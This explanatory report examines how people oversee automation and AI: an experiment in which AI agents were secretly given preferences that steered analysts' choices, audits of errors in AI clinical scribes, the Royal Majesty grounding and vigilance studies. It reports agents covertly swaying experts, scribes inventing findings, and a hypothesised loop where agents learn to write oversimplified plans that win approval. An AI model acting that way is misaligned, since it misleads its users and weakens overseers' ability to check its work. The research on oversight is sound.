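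The analysts faced four choices of method, each with two defensible options. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes several of them, such as whether to measure success by crop per hectare or by yield relative to operating costs, and whether to assess the programme for all the cooperative's members or only for the farms that had enrolled. Without the analysts' knowledge, a coin flip decided which option each analyst's agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make an honest case for that option, without distorting the data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

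Analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, whereas 50 per cent would have meant it had no influence. Some had stated a preference before the agent made its case. Mediafax reports that these analysts switched 60 per cent of the time when the agent argued for the other option and 6 per cent of the time when it agreed with them, so few would have changed their minds if it had not argued against them.

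Both options were reasonable, so following the agent was not a mistake here. An analyst who sees little difference between two methods may sensibly let one good argument decide, which could account for much of the 86 per cent. This explanation is less convincing for the analysts who had taken the opposite side and then switched. But they too may have held their first view loosely, and a competent analyst will sometimes change their mind after hearing a good argument.

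The agents' leanings had less influence on the final recommendation. When the agent favoured expansion, 54 per cent of the analysts recommended it, compared with 36 per cent when the agent did not. TecnoAndroid reports that the effect on the recommendation as a whole was statistically significant in a simple comparison (*p* = 0.037) but not in the main analysis, which accounted for the analysts' backgrounds (*p* = 0.069). Both figures come from one-sided tests, which are easier to pass than the usual two-sided tests. The experiment had only 50 participants, too few to settle whether this effect was real.

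Herdagdelen and colleagues say the effect was weaker because the recommendation depended more on the numerical results and on the threshold the programme had to meet. But the analysts had produced those results with methods that the agent had mostly chosen. In an exploratory analysis, the four coin flips about method alone predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations to expand or end the programme, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common answer. A manager who checked whether the recommendation followed from the numbers would probably have found that it did, and would have had no reason to suspect that a coin flip had helped to determine them.

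The analysts' own accounts would not have helped the manager much either. Afterwards they remembered most of their decisions correctly, and just over half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When Herdagdelen and colleagues asked them to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. They weren't necessarily hiding the agent's role, since people justifying a choice normally give their reasons and leave out where they first heard them.

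### How much the experiment proves

The experiment covered one task, one profession and one model, Claude Opus 4.8. Herdagdelen and colleagues made the agents' preferences stronger than usual to measure the effect, so ordinary agents may influence people less. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) adds that the team registered its analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. This weakens the assurance that the team chose its tests before seeing any data, but the effect on methods is large enough that it is unlikely to depend on the choice of test.

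Another 11 analysts chose to do the task without an agent. They took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for the 50 who used one, and six of the 11 made serious errors of method, compared with three of the 50. The analysts who worked alone had less experience on average, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the agent. But a company that cares only about avoiding serious errors could read these results as a reason to use the agent.

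The experiment also can't show how often analysts would accept bad advice, because the agents argued only for defensible options. TecnoAndroid describes research by Marcoccia, Capraro and Quattrociocchi that did test bad advice. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always say that they didn't know. They chose that option far less often when an AI system gave them wrong suggestions. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying them for right answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly. This is close to a worst case, because the questions were hard and the suggestions were always wrong. Specialists working in their own field might do better.

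If many people use the same model, its preferences matter even when every option is reasonable. Suppose two analysts would otherwise choose at random between two options, and each follows the same model's preference 86 per cent of the time. They then agree in about 76 per cent of cases, because both follow the model (0.86²) or both reject it (0.14²), compared with half the time without the model. Across four independent choices, the chance that they agree on all of them rises from about 6 per cent to 33 per cent. A manager who asked for a second opinion might take this agreement as confirmation, although much of it came from the shared model.

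### Asking for an opinion first

Mediafax lists some remedies the researchers propose. An agent could present the case for both options, or ask for the expert's opinion before giving its own. Organisations could also specify which decisions must stay with people.

Presenting both sides would probably help most with choices the agent recognises as open, and less with those it makes without mentioning them, such as most of the execution decisions in a coding session.

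Asking for an opinion first is unlikely to be enough by itself, since most of the analysts who had stated a preference gave it up when the agent disagreed. But it would at least leave a record, so a second reviewer could concentrate on the points where the expert had changed their mind instead of reading the whole analysis again.

Some reviewers already have a view of their own, such as a doctor checking software's notes on a consultation they just held. Others have to form one from scratch, which takes time. An analyst with four choices to make in an hour can write down a preference for each, but a reviewer with 19 pieces of work in the queue would fall further behind by doing the same.

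## Clinical note-taking: doctors sign what the software wrote

An ambient scribe is software that records and transcribes a medical consultation, then drafts a note for the clinician to edit and sign. It is probably the most widespread product called "ambient" AI. By January 2026, 556 clinicians in the University of Wisconsin's health system were using one, for about 64 per cent of the notes it could have drafted (Afshar and Baumann, 2026, *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*).

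The doctor has to start the recording but doesn't need to give the software any more instructions while talking to the patient. The software then drafts a note, which the doctor must sign and can check against a fresh memory of the visit.

### One visit, from microphone to signature

Meijer and de Jong (2026) describe in *Transforming Cardiology with AI* how this works at their hospital in Amsterdam. The doctor asks for the patient's consent and taps a phone, which acts only as a microphone. After the visit, the phone uploads the audio. Speech recognition produces a transcript, a language model turns the transcript into a structured note, and the draft appears in the patient's record within 15 to 60 seconds. The system deletes the audio a week later.

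Errors can enter the note at several points. Suppose a man comes in with his wife because he has stomach pain. He says he takes pantoprazole for his stomach and has lost weight. His wife mentions her own anxiety medicine. The doctor presses on his abdomen and finds a tender spot, but doesn't say so aloud.

| Where the error enters | Example | Can the doctor spot it without the recording? |
|---|---|---|
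| Before the recording | The tender spot, which nobody mentioned aloud | Only by remembering it |
| Mishearing | The wrong drug or dose | Easily if the result is absurd, less easily if it is another real drug |
| Wrong attribution | The wife's medicine on the husband's list | If the doctor remembers who takes it |
| Omission | No mention of the weight loss | Only by remembering it, since nothing in the text points to it |
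| Invention | Normal heart sounds, though the doctor never listened | Usually, if the doctor reads that line soon after the visit |

Similar errors occur in practice. Meijer and de Jong saw "pantoprazole" recorded as the Dutch for "plant care", and nebivolol, a heart drug, as "patient reports no fun". Nobody would sign those after reading them. Plausible substitutions are more worrying because they are easier to miss. Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026) reports that in simulated consultations, 12 of 20 scribes recorded a different drug from the one prescribed.

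Some errors in the note come from the conversation itself. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* describes a test with 20 planted interpreter mistakes. One scribe copied 11 of them into the note, and another copied 12. A doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language could not have caught these mistakes even by listening to the recording.

The doctor can catch details that the software invented more easily than anyone who reads the note later. In *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), two of the three products tested wrote up physical examinations after telephone consultations. The doctor on the call knows that no examination took place, but a colleague who opens the record a month later may treat the findings as fact.

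### The two trials

The journal *NEJM AI* published two randomised trials of AI scribes in late 2025. Lukac, Turner and colleagues ran one at UCLA, reported in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, and Afshar and Baumann ran the other at Wisconsin.

| | UCLA | Wisconsin |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 238 doctors | 66 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
| Product | Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla | Abridge |
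| Design | Two scribe groups and a control group for two months | Three groups that started at different times over 24 weeks |
| Use of the scribe | 34% of visits (DAX), 30% (Nabla) | Median of 71% |
| Writing time | 9.5% less per note with Nabla than in the control group, no clear change with DAX | About 22 minutes less a day |
| Burnout measures | Small improvements with both products | Exhaustion and disengagement 0.44 points lower on a five-point scale |
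| Accuracy | Doctors reported significant inaccuracies "occasionally" | An AI judge gave an average of 4.44 out of 5 |

The time savings at UCLA were small. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, users of the AI scribe Nabla cut their average time per note by 41 seconds, to 3 minutes 49 seconds, but the control group also sped up by 18 seconds. The difference of 23 seconds comes to about eight minutes over 20 notes. Doctors used Nabla in fewer than a third of their visits, so it may have saved more time per note when they did use it.

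The Wisconsin result for time spent on notes held up when the researchers removed extreme values, but an apparent fall in after-hours work did not. The rise in professional fulfilment, the other main outcome besides burnout, was not significant. A larger study without random assignment covered 1,809 scribe users at five academic health systems. It found 16 minutes less documentation per eight-hour shift and no significant fall in after-hours work, according to MDLinx's *AI scribes hit the ‘modest savings’ chapter* (2026).

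Rebecca Mishuris, one of that study's researchers, doubts that such modest savings fully explain the changes in burnout, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*. Doctors may value looking at the patient instead of the keyboard. They also knew whether they had a scribe, and people who hope a tool will help may report less exhaustion for that reason. The trials are still better evidence than studies without a control group, whose results conflict. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9 to 38.8 per cent in 30 days, while *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* found no significant change. Doctors in the second study reported saving hours a week, but the records of frequent users showed an average saving of 13.6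 minutes a day.

The UCLA trial measured accuracy by asking the doctors for their impressions, and the Wisconsin trial used a language model to score 7,966 notes. Neither figure comes from doctors checking the notes against recordings.

### How often the drafts are wrong

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), from the University of California, Davis, is the most useful audit of real drafts. Thirty-one doctors rated 356 drafts from their own visits in the summer of 2024. They found omissions in 18 per cent of the drafts, invented information in 11.5 per cent, and statements from the visit that were recorded incorrectly or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3 per cent. They rated errors in 19 drafts (5.3 per cent) as a serious risk to the patient if nobody corrected them. One draft left out a scan that the doctor had discussed,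 and another wrongly said the patient had diabetes.

These doctors could report only the errors they noticed, so the true rates may be higher. They were also volunteers using a 2024 product, and newer products may be better or worse.

Fox and colleagues tested three more recent commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026, on 142 consultations, some recorded and some scripted. They compared the 565 resulting notes with transcripts, using AI models to search for errors and then other model runs to try to refute each one. At least one error survived in 31.3 per cent of the notes. The products had no access to a patient record, which would have supplied names and dates. Leaving out invented identities and dates lowers the figure to 24.8 per cent. Two doctors checked separate samples of the surviving errors and agreed that 32 of 33 were errors.

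When Fox and colleagues gave the same model a lenient instruction instead of a strict one, the share of suspected errors it confirmed rose from 9.3 to 79 per cent. Between 28 and 97 per cent of the notes in their sample contained an error, depending on the standard. A hospital therefore can't compare two products by their makers' published error rates unless both makers counted errors the same way.

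### What doctors change and what they miss

Taylor and colleagues also obtained editing records for 960 notes. Doctors changed a median of 9 per cent of the words and left 14.9 per cent of the notes untouched. The doctors who rated drafts found nothing wrong with 68 per cent of them, so an unedited note isn't evidence of carelessness. But individual doctors changed, on average, anywhere from 1.9 to 69.3 per cent of the words, and the drafts probably didn't vary that much in quality.

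Many of the corrections matter to patients. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 edited notes from the University of California, Irvine, and found that 40 per cent of edits concerned tests, procedures or other orders and 27 per cent concerned medicines. One clinician changed "one pump" of an epilepsy drug to 500 mg. Only about 7 per cent of edits concerned tone or how certain the note sounded. Clinicians evidently catch clinical mistakes, but a record of edits does not show the ones they missed.

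To measure how many errors doctors miss, researchers have to plant some, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands. The clearest medical figures come from mammograms rather than notes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. The radiologists could see the image throughout, whereas a doctor checking a note usually works from memory. But remembering what a patient said an hour ago may be easier than reading a mammogram.

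Suppose a doctor signs 20 notes a day, 5 per cent of the drafts contain a significant error, and the doctor catches half of those errors. On average, the drafts then contain one significant error a day, and the doctor misses one every two days. The 5 per cent is close to what Taylor and colleagues found, but the catch rate is a guess. A doctor who caught 90 per cent would miss one error every ten working days, and one who caught as small a share as Anthropic's testers did would miss one nearly every day.

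### Why omissions are harder to validate

A doctor can check a false statement in a note, such as "patient has diabetes," by comparing it with what they remember. To notice that the note leaves out a patient's weight loss, the doctor has to recall the visit without a prompt and then look for what is missing. Maxim Topaz, who studies AI in nursing at Columbia University, told Federal Practitioner that omissions are harder to spot than fabrications because the rest of the note still reads coherently.

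Deciding what counts as an omission also takes judgement. A good note leaves out most of the conversation, and two doctors may disagree about whether a remark about tiredness belongs in it. This may be one reason audits differ so much. Omissions made up 54 to 86 per cent of all errors in the earlier audits that Fox and colleagues compared, but 23 per cent in their own. The results are much closer when counted by note, with omissions in 15.4 per cent of the notes they audited and 18 per cent of those at Davis.

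Language models have particular trouble noticing missing information. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), by the same team, tested AI judges on pairs of notes that differed by one error. The judges scored the flawed note lower in 79 to 94 per cent of pairs when the error was an added or altered statement, but in only 50 to 63 per cent when it was an omission. Guessing would have given 50 per cent. A high thoroughness score from an AI judge, such as the 4.57 out of 5 at Wisconsin, is therefore weak evidence that nothing important was missing.

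The judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. But the better of two such methods flagged only 37 per cent of the notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6 per cent of the complete ones. Neither method can recover a tender spot that the doctor never mentioned, because it isn't in the transcript. The doctor could say such findings aloud during the examination.

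Whether people share this weakness is less certain. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which doctors caught planted omissions about as often as planted factual errors. This is evidence against omissions being harder for doctors to notice, although the doctors may have missed many of both.

A doctor could use the method that helped the AI judges and list the main points of the visit before opening the draft. Anything on the list but missing from the note would then stand out. But the doctor would be writing part of the note by hand, which is the work the scribe was supposed to remove. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) raises the same objection to checking for omissions in general.

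### Does the time saved depend on lighter checking?

The time saved in the UCLA trial could have come from doctors skimming the drafts. If the whole 23-second average saving came from the 30 per cent of visits in which doctors used Nabla, they saved an average of about 78 seconds on each of those visits. A hypothetical 400-word draft takes 100 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. A doctor who skimmed it in 20 seconds would save 80 seconds, roughly the whole saving. The trial measured how long doctors spent on notes but not how carefully they read them, so it can't show whether they skimmed.

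Some evidence suggests that doctors can read drafts carefully and still save time. Meijer and de Jong insist on reading every line, and their clinic still spent about 30 per cent less time on documentation per visit in its first evaluation. They say that waiting for the draft and checking it somewhat lengthens the gap between patients. As specialists, they were used to signing junior doctors' notes after a quick scan, but they found this unsafe with a scribe because it made mistakes they didn't expect. Their account covers one department of early adopters, and they don't report how many errors they missed.

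How much time an AI scribe saves also depends on what it replaces. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, describes one emergency department where doctors spent 4.3 minutes on an adult patient's note with an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with a human one. Wisconsin has cut the number of clinicians who use remote human scribes from 250 to 35, saving $4.4 million. The clinicians who lost their scribes may now be doing checks that a trained person used to do for them, and the $4.4 million would not account for that time.

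Researchers could test whether the time savings are real by planting errors in drafts and recording how long each doctor spends reading and what share of the errors they catch. The savings would be real if the fastest doctors caught as many errors as the slowest.

### Who is responsible for a signed note

Meijer and de Jong write that clinicians remain fully responsible for whatever they sign. This rule is simple, and it gives responsibility to the person who knows most about the visit. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed 141 British general practitioners who used scribes. Half were slightly concerned about the legal risks, and 44 per cent said they found errors in 10 to 30 per cent of the documentation.

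The signing doctor controls only part of what determines the error rate. The hospital or health authority chooses the product, and the vendor can change it at any time. Afshar and Baumann warn that a scribe may not work the same way in week 15 as in week 2. In Ontario, doctors could choose among 20 approved vendors, but the auditor general, Shelley Spence, found gaps in how the province's purchasing agency had evaluated accuracy, according to CHCH. A doctor who reasonably relied on that approval would still be the one signing the note.

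A signature also doesn't show whether anyone read the text. If a patient disputes a note a month later, the Amsterdam hospital will already have deleted the audio. Keeping it longer would help settle such disputes and let auditors check signed notes, but the hospital would have to protect many more recordings of private conversations.

### Notes written by hand also contain errors

Defenders of scribes can reply, with good evidence, that doctors forget things and make mistakes when they write notes themselves. Fox and colleagues compared 98 notes that clinicians had written for two public research collections with transcripts of the same consultations. Every note differed materially from its transcript, with an average of 10.7 differences per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. In the first collection, more than half of the differences were missing facts. AI models counted the differences,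 and some of the missing facts may have been sensible to leave out.

In comparisons under the same conditions, clinicians have mostly written better notes than AI scribes. The Veterans Health Administration gave recordings of five simulated visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. The human notes scored higher in all five cases, according to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). The largest gap was for a patient with back pain, where the human notes scored 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes scored 20.3. However, the clinicians did not have to write these notes between appointments in a busy clinic. Fox and colleagues also cite a study by a scribe vendor, which found invented content in 31 per cent of its AI notes and 20 per cent of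 doctors' notes on the same visits.

At Wisconsin, notes written with the scribe supported the diagnosis on the final bill better than notes written without it, scoring 6.87 out of 10 against 5.94. The comparison covered 6,110 notes and used a standard set by professional coders. This measure matters to a hospital's income, but a note that scores well can still contain other errors, such as a wrong dose.

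The Veterans study compared doctors' notes with raw drafts, but patients' records contain drafts that a doctor has edited. Taylor Anderson, who led an earlier audit of scribes, told Federal Practitioner that no research had examined those final notes. Nobody can say which method leaves more errors in the record until someone checks both the final notes and notes written by hand against recordings.

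A software error can also affect more patients than a doctor's error. A tired doctor who forgets to record an allergy affects one patient, while an update that made a scribe drop allergies would affect every clinic using it from the same day. Wisconsin looks for sudden changes in its documentation and usage figures over rolling two-week periods and investigates any it finds. These figures could show doctors spending longer on their notes, but they might not change at all if the doctors hadn't noticed the missing allergies.

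## The Royal Majesty and the laboratory: failing to notice a fault

A doctor can look at a scribe's draft before it is used, but an autopilot keeps steering whether or not anyone is watching, and it may look normal after it has failed. In June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for more than 33 hours with experienced officers in charge, then ran aground 17 nautical miles from where they thought it was. Its autopilot was ordinary automation, not AI, but investigators reconstructed the accident in enough detail to show how several people missed the same fault.

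### A loose cable

The ship left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June with 1,509 people aboard. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the cable to the GPS antenna came apart within about an hour. The cable ran exposed across the roof of the bridge, where people could trip over it. The satellite signal first failed at 12:52, came back briefly at 13:09 and was gone for good by 13:12.

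Without the signal, the GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning. It took the last known position and estimated each later one from the ship's compass heading and speed, without correcting for wind and current. An east-north-easterly wind was pushing the ship sideways, and the error grew by an average of about half a mile an hour. The map on the officers' radar display kept showing the ship within 200 metres of its planned track.

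At 22:25 on 10 June the ship hit a shoal ten miles east of Nantucket Island. No one was injured, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The NTSB says the fault went unnoticed for more than 34 hours, though its own record of the GPS signal suggests about 33 and a half.

### Warnings that reached nobody

The receiver gave four signs that it had lost the satellites. It chirped for one second, showed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on its small screen, marked its data as invalid, and closed a switch that could have set off an external alarm. The receiver was in the chart room behind the bridge console, so the officers probably didn't hear the chirp, and nobody had connected an external alarm to the switch.

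The autopilot did not read the mark for invalid data. Its maker, STN Atlas, had expected a failed GPS receiver to send blank positions or repeat the same one. Raytheon, which made the receiver, had designed it to keep sending estimated positions under the GPS label and change only the mark. Each design made sense alone, but together they kept the autopilot from detecting the failure.

The autopilot also checked the GPS position against its own dead-reckoning estimate and sounded a loud alarm if the two were more than 200 metres apart. Once the GPS receiver had switched to dead reckoning, both positions came from the same compass and speed sensor, so they agreed however far the ship drifted.

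The officers had learned to rely on this alarm. On earlier voyages, the GPS signal had often failed for a few minutes, which usually set off the alarm and made the map jump about. "SOL" and "DR" also appeared each time, so the officers got used to the letters and acted on the alarm instead. The NTSB calls this a primary/backup inversion, a term from the aviation researchers Wiener and Curry for when people stop reading the main indicator and wait for the backup warning.

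### The missed chances

| When | What the officers could have noticed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Every hour | "SOL" and "DR" on the screen from which they copied the position | They plotted the position on a paper chart, which then agreed with the map |
| All voyage | The true position on Loran-C, a navigation system that uses radio stations on land | They kept it as a backup and made no deliberate comparison |
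| 18:45 on 10 June | A buoy on the radar, about where they expected the one at the entrance to the shipping lane | Glare hid it, and the chief officer assumed it was the right one |
| From 20:30 | A yellow light, then red lights high up on Nantucket's radio towers | Lookouts reported them, but the second officer did nothing |
| Before 21:45 | The absence of the next buoy in the lane | The second officer told the captain he had seen it |
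| The last 40 minutes | Shallow water | The depth alarm was still on its harbour setting of zero |
| After 22:10 | Blue and white water straight ahead | A lookout reported it, and the ship sailed through it |

Every hour an officer had to stop and write down the ship's position, but this couldn't reveal the error because the position came from the faulty receiver. Anyone who read the automatic log on the rear wall of the bridge would have seen that something was wrong. The log took its course from the GPS, and for most of the voyage it recorded only due north and south-south-west, while the ship was heading north-north-west.

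The chief officer testified that he had compared the two navigation systems at 17:00 and 18:00 and found their positions about a mile apart. If the drift was steady, the ship was about 14 miles off course by then. The NTSB found no sign that Loran-C had been faulty.

The captain checked on his officers several times that evening. He visited or phoned the bridge, looked at the chart and the map, and asked whether they had seen the buoys. The chief officer said yes without mentioning that he had seen the first one only on radar. The second officer never saw the next one, but he had checked that the GPS showed the ship on track, so he assumed the radar had missed the buoy. The chart, the map and both officers' reports agreed, but all of them depended on the GPS receiver.

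Two fishing crews noticed the problem first. At 20:42 one of them called by radio for the cruise ship at the *Royal Majesty*'s true position, and wanted to say that large cruise ships didn't normally go there. The call was in English but didn't sound urgent, and the crews were otherwise talking to each other in Portuguese. The NTSB found it reasonable that the second officer did not respond.

### Was it automation or bad seamanship?

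Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* complains that the investigators focused on automation "to the virtual exclusion of basics". This is a fair complaint about the last two hours. An officer who sees strange lights and can't find a buoy should check his position, whatever equipment he has. Setting the radar to 12 miles instead of 6 would have shown him the island. But the NTSB did criticise the officers' watchkeeping and named the second officer's inaction as one of the causes.

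Three officers stood nine watches between the failure and the grounding, and neither they nor the captain noticed the letters on the receiver. They all knew what the letters meant, and the investigators ruled out fatigue. None of them had worked on a bridge this automated before. The second officer had learned the system in three weeks on the job, mostly by watching colleagues use it while it was working properly. One officer's carelessness can't explain why everyone missed the fault. It seems more likely that the arrangement of the bridge made it easy to miss, and that the second officer then ignored the evidence that could still have saved the ship.

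### Why people stop watching

People get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they keep watch, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) cites Norman Mackworth's studies, published in 1950, as showing that even highly motivated people can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Bainbridge concludes that nobody can watch for unlikely faults unaided, so an automatic alarm has to do it. That leaves the problem of who will notice when the alarm stops working.

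During a four-hour watch on the *Royal Majesty*, officers plotted positions, looked out for other ships and talked to the lookouts, rather than staring at one dial. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment closer to this situation, in which people supervised automation while doing other work.

The researchers gave 24 adults a simple flight simulation with three tasks. Participants kept a moving target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel in several tanks by hand. Automation handled the third task, watching four gauges and correcting any that went out of range. Sixteen faults occurred in every ten minutes. When the automation missed one, the participant had ten seconds to notice the gauge and press a key. All participants were told that the automation was imperfect and that they had to catch the faults it missed.

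The groups differed only in how often the automation failed:

| Group | Faults missed by the automation in each ten minutes |
|---|---|
| Constant, high reliability | 2 of 16 |
| Constant, low reliability | 7 of 16 |
| Varying reliability | 2 and 7, in alternate periods |

All groups detected faults at a similar rate at first. After 40 minutes, people with varying automation were catching more than 80 per cent of the faults it missed, while detection remained low in the two constant groups. The researchers switched the automation off without warning for the final 20 minutes. The constant groups improved but still detected fewer faults than the group with varying automation.

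People with constant automation did about equally badly whether it missed two faults or seven. People usually miss a larger share of signals when signals are rarer, so the group with seven should have done better. With only 24 people split between four schedules, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of the failure rate. The difference between constant and varying automation was much clearer, even though both groups had an average of 4.5 failures in ten minutes. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that people who meet unchanging automation decide early on how good it is and stop reconsidering.

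In a 1993 article, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported that the gap emerged after about 20 minutes, and that people who only had to watch the gauges detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. The poor performance therefore came from dividing attention between the automation and other work. Anyone who supervises an agent while doing their own job divides their attention in the same way.

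Signals were not really rare in these simulations, so the result for people with a single task need not contradict the half-hour limit. The most reliable automation in the 1992 experiment failed every five minutes. The *Royal Majesty*'s navigation equipment had worked well for about three years, apart from short, easily recognised interruptions. Long periods of reliability probably make monitoring worse than it was in the laboratory, but a two-hour experiment with 24 people can't show by how much.

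*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, finds that both experts and beginners monitor automation poorly and that simple practice doesn't cure this. It also concludes that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals. Reminding the officers to be careful would therefore probably have achieved little. Training them to make a specific comparison with Loran-C might have helped more, because it would have given them new information.

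### Bainbridge's ironies

Poor monitoring is one part of Bainbridge's argument. The other concerns the person who does notice the fault and has to take over. She wrote mainly about chemical and power plants, and her argument runs in five steps:

1. Designers automate every task they know how to automate. The operator gets what is left, which is to watch the machine and step in when it fails.
2. Operators lose practice. A skilled operator moves a plant to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, whereas a beginner overshoots and has to correct. An expert who has only watched for a long time may have become a beginner again.
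3. Their knowledge fades as well, because people learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing the results. The first supervisors of an automated plant have often run it by hand, but their successors never will have.
4. They lose track of the plant's present state. Operators who ran a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who must suddenly take over has no time for that.
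5. They have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, and so need more skill than on an ordinary day.

The best automation leaves people least prepared to step in, because they rarely have to. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful systems may therefore need the greatest investment in training.

She adds that a company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so the person can't verify each decision in time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. The second officer was in this position when he looked at a map that showed the ship on track.

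*Ironies of Automation* is a short theoretical paper that cites studies of plant operators and pilots but doesn't measure how quickly anyone's skills decline. The *Royal Majesty* case supports only some of the steps. The captain had been at sea for 32 years and the chief officer for 24, much of it on older ships. When the ship suddenly swerved, the captain ran to the bridge, switched on the second radar, saw the island and ordered a sharp turn within about five minutes. He still knew what to do, but the officers had lost awareness of the ship's position (the fourth step) more than a day earlier without knowing it.

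In another experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, eighteen people handed one of the three simulator tasks to automation for ten minutes and then took it back, four times in all. They performed no worse when they resumed the task. But while the automation was running, they noticed only between a quarter and a half of the small irregularities that the researchers had built into it, so their awareness had declined even though their skill had not. The result on skill is reassuring about short breaks from practice, but Bainbridge was concerned with operators who might not touch the controls for months.

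### The same argument about AI agents

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. Its central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than its user can follow, so the user falls back on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation. As the agent does more, the user gets less practice at the underlying task and becomes less able to judge the agent's work.

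They also describe a feedback loop that starts when a tired user approves an agent's plan without reading it properly. If the developer treats approvals as a sign of good work and trains the next version on them, the agent may learn to write confident, oversimplified plans that are easy to approve. Users then read even less carefully. This can happen without the agent intending to deceive anyone, because training favours whatever gets approved.

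This is a position paper with no new experiment, and some of its claims have much more support than others. Other researchers have shown repeatedly that people over-rely on automated advice. The claim that months of using agents makes people worse supervisors is an inference. Mitchell and colleagues support it with studies of skill loss in other settings, developers' accounts of their own boredom, and early evidence that people who write essays with a language model show less connectivity between brain regions. However, connectivity during essay writing doesn't measure how well someone can catch an agent's mistakes. The feedback loop has the least support, and Mitchell and colleagues themselves call it "potential".

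"Degrades" also covers both reduced attention and lost skill, which need different remedies. A user who reads less carefully after 50 permission prompts may recover after a break. Anthropic's testers, who caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session, may have had this problem. A break won't help a user who can no longer write the code that the agent writes. To measure skill loss, researchers would have to test people on the same kind of task without AI before and after months of using it, and compare them with others who had kept working by hand. Comparing people with and without AI on a single day can't separate lost skill from reduced effort.

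Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise and keep track of. The *Royal Majesty* gives a further reason for doubt, because its officers adapted to their equipment over the years by learning to wait for the alarm.

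### Trying the remedies on the ship

Mitchell and colleagues collect a long list of remedies from earlier research and add a few of their own. The list includes rotating people between tasks, enforced breaks, regular work without AI, and "strategic friction", which means deliberately making the user think before accepting the agent's answer. Nobody has tested all the remedies together. The Royal Majesty's grounding is a useful test case for some of them because its causes are known.

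Rotation would not have helped. The officers already changed every four hours and had eight hours off between watches, so each new officer was rested but took over the same wrong position. At the 20:00 handover, the chief officer did not mention that he hadn't confirmed the buoy by eye, so the second officer took a guess as fact. Rotation can relieve tired people, but it also creates more handovers at which doubts can go unmentioned.

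Only some kinds of friction would have helped. Plotting the position by hand every hour was already a kind of friction, but it failed because the officers could just copy the GPS position. Bainbridge had warned 12 years earlier that people can keep a log of numbers without noticing what the numbers are. One of the proposals is for users to record their own view before seeing the agent's. On the ship, an officer would have plotted the Loran-C position before looking at the GPS. This would have taken little extra work and made the error plain on paper by the first evening.

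**Practice without automation** might have had the same effect. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or using a simulator where that is impractical. An officer who navigated by Loran-C for half an hour would have kept up an old skill and found the fault. A programmer who occasionally fixes a bug without the agent might discover that they no longer understand part of the code. This practice slows work that day, which a manager can easily see, while its benefit may never become visible.

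**Heartbeat signals** are messages that a system sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running, so that silence raises an alarm. They work well when a program crashes. An ordinary heartbeat would have been useless on the *Royal Majesty* because the receiver never stopped sending positions. STN Atlas had in effect relied on one by expecting a failed receiver to fall silent or send blanks. The signal has to show whether the system is still getting the data it depends on. "Last satellite fix: 27 hours ago" would have been hard to misread. Similarly, a mail assistant that reports "no urgent messages" every morning may have lost its connection to the mailbox, so it should also give the time of the last message it received.

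**Planted faults** test whether the supervisor is still paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues call them canaries and suggest that a supervisor who misses one could be given a break or retrained. Bainbridge had considered a similar idea and warned that operators will stop trusting a computer that seems to fail more often. She cites a study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. Telling people right after each planted fault that it was a test might prevent the loss of trust.

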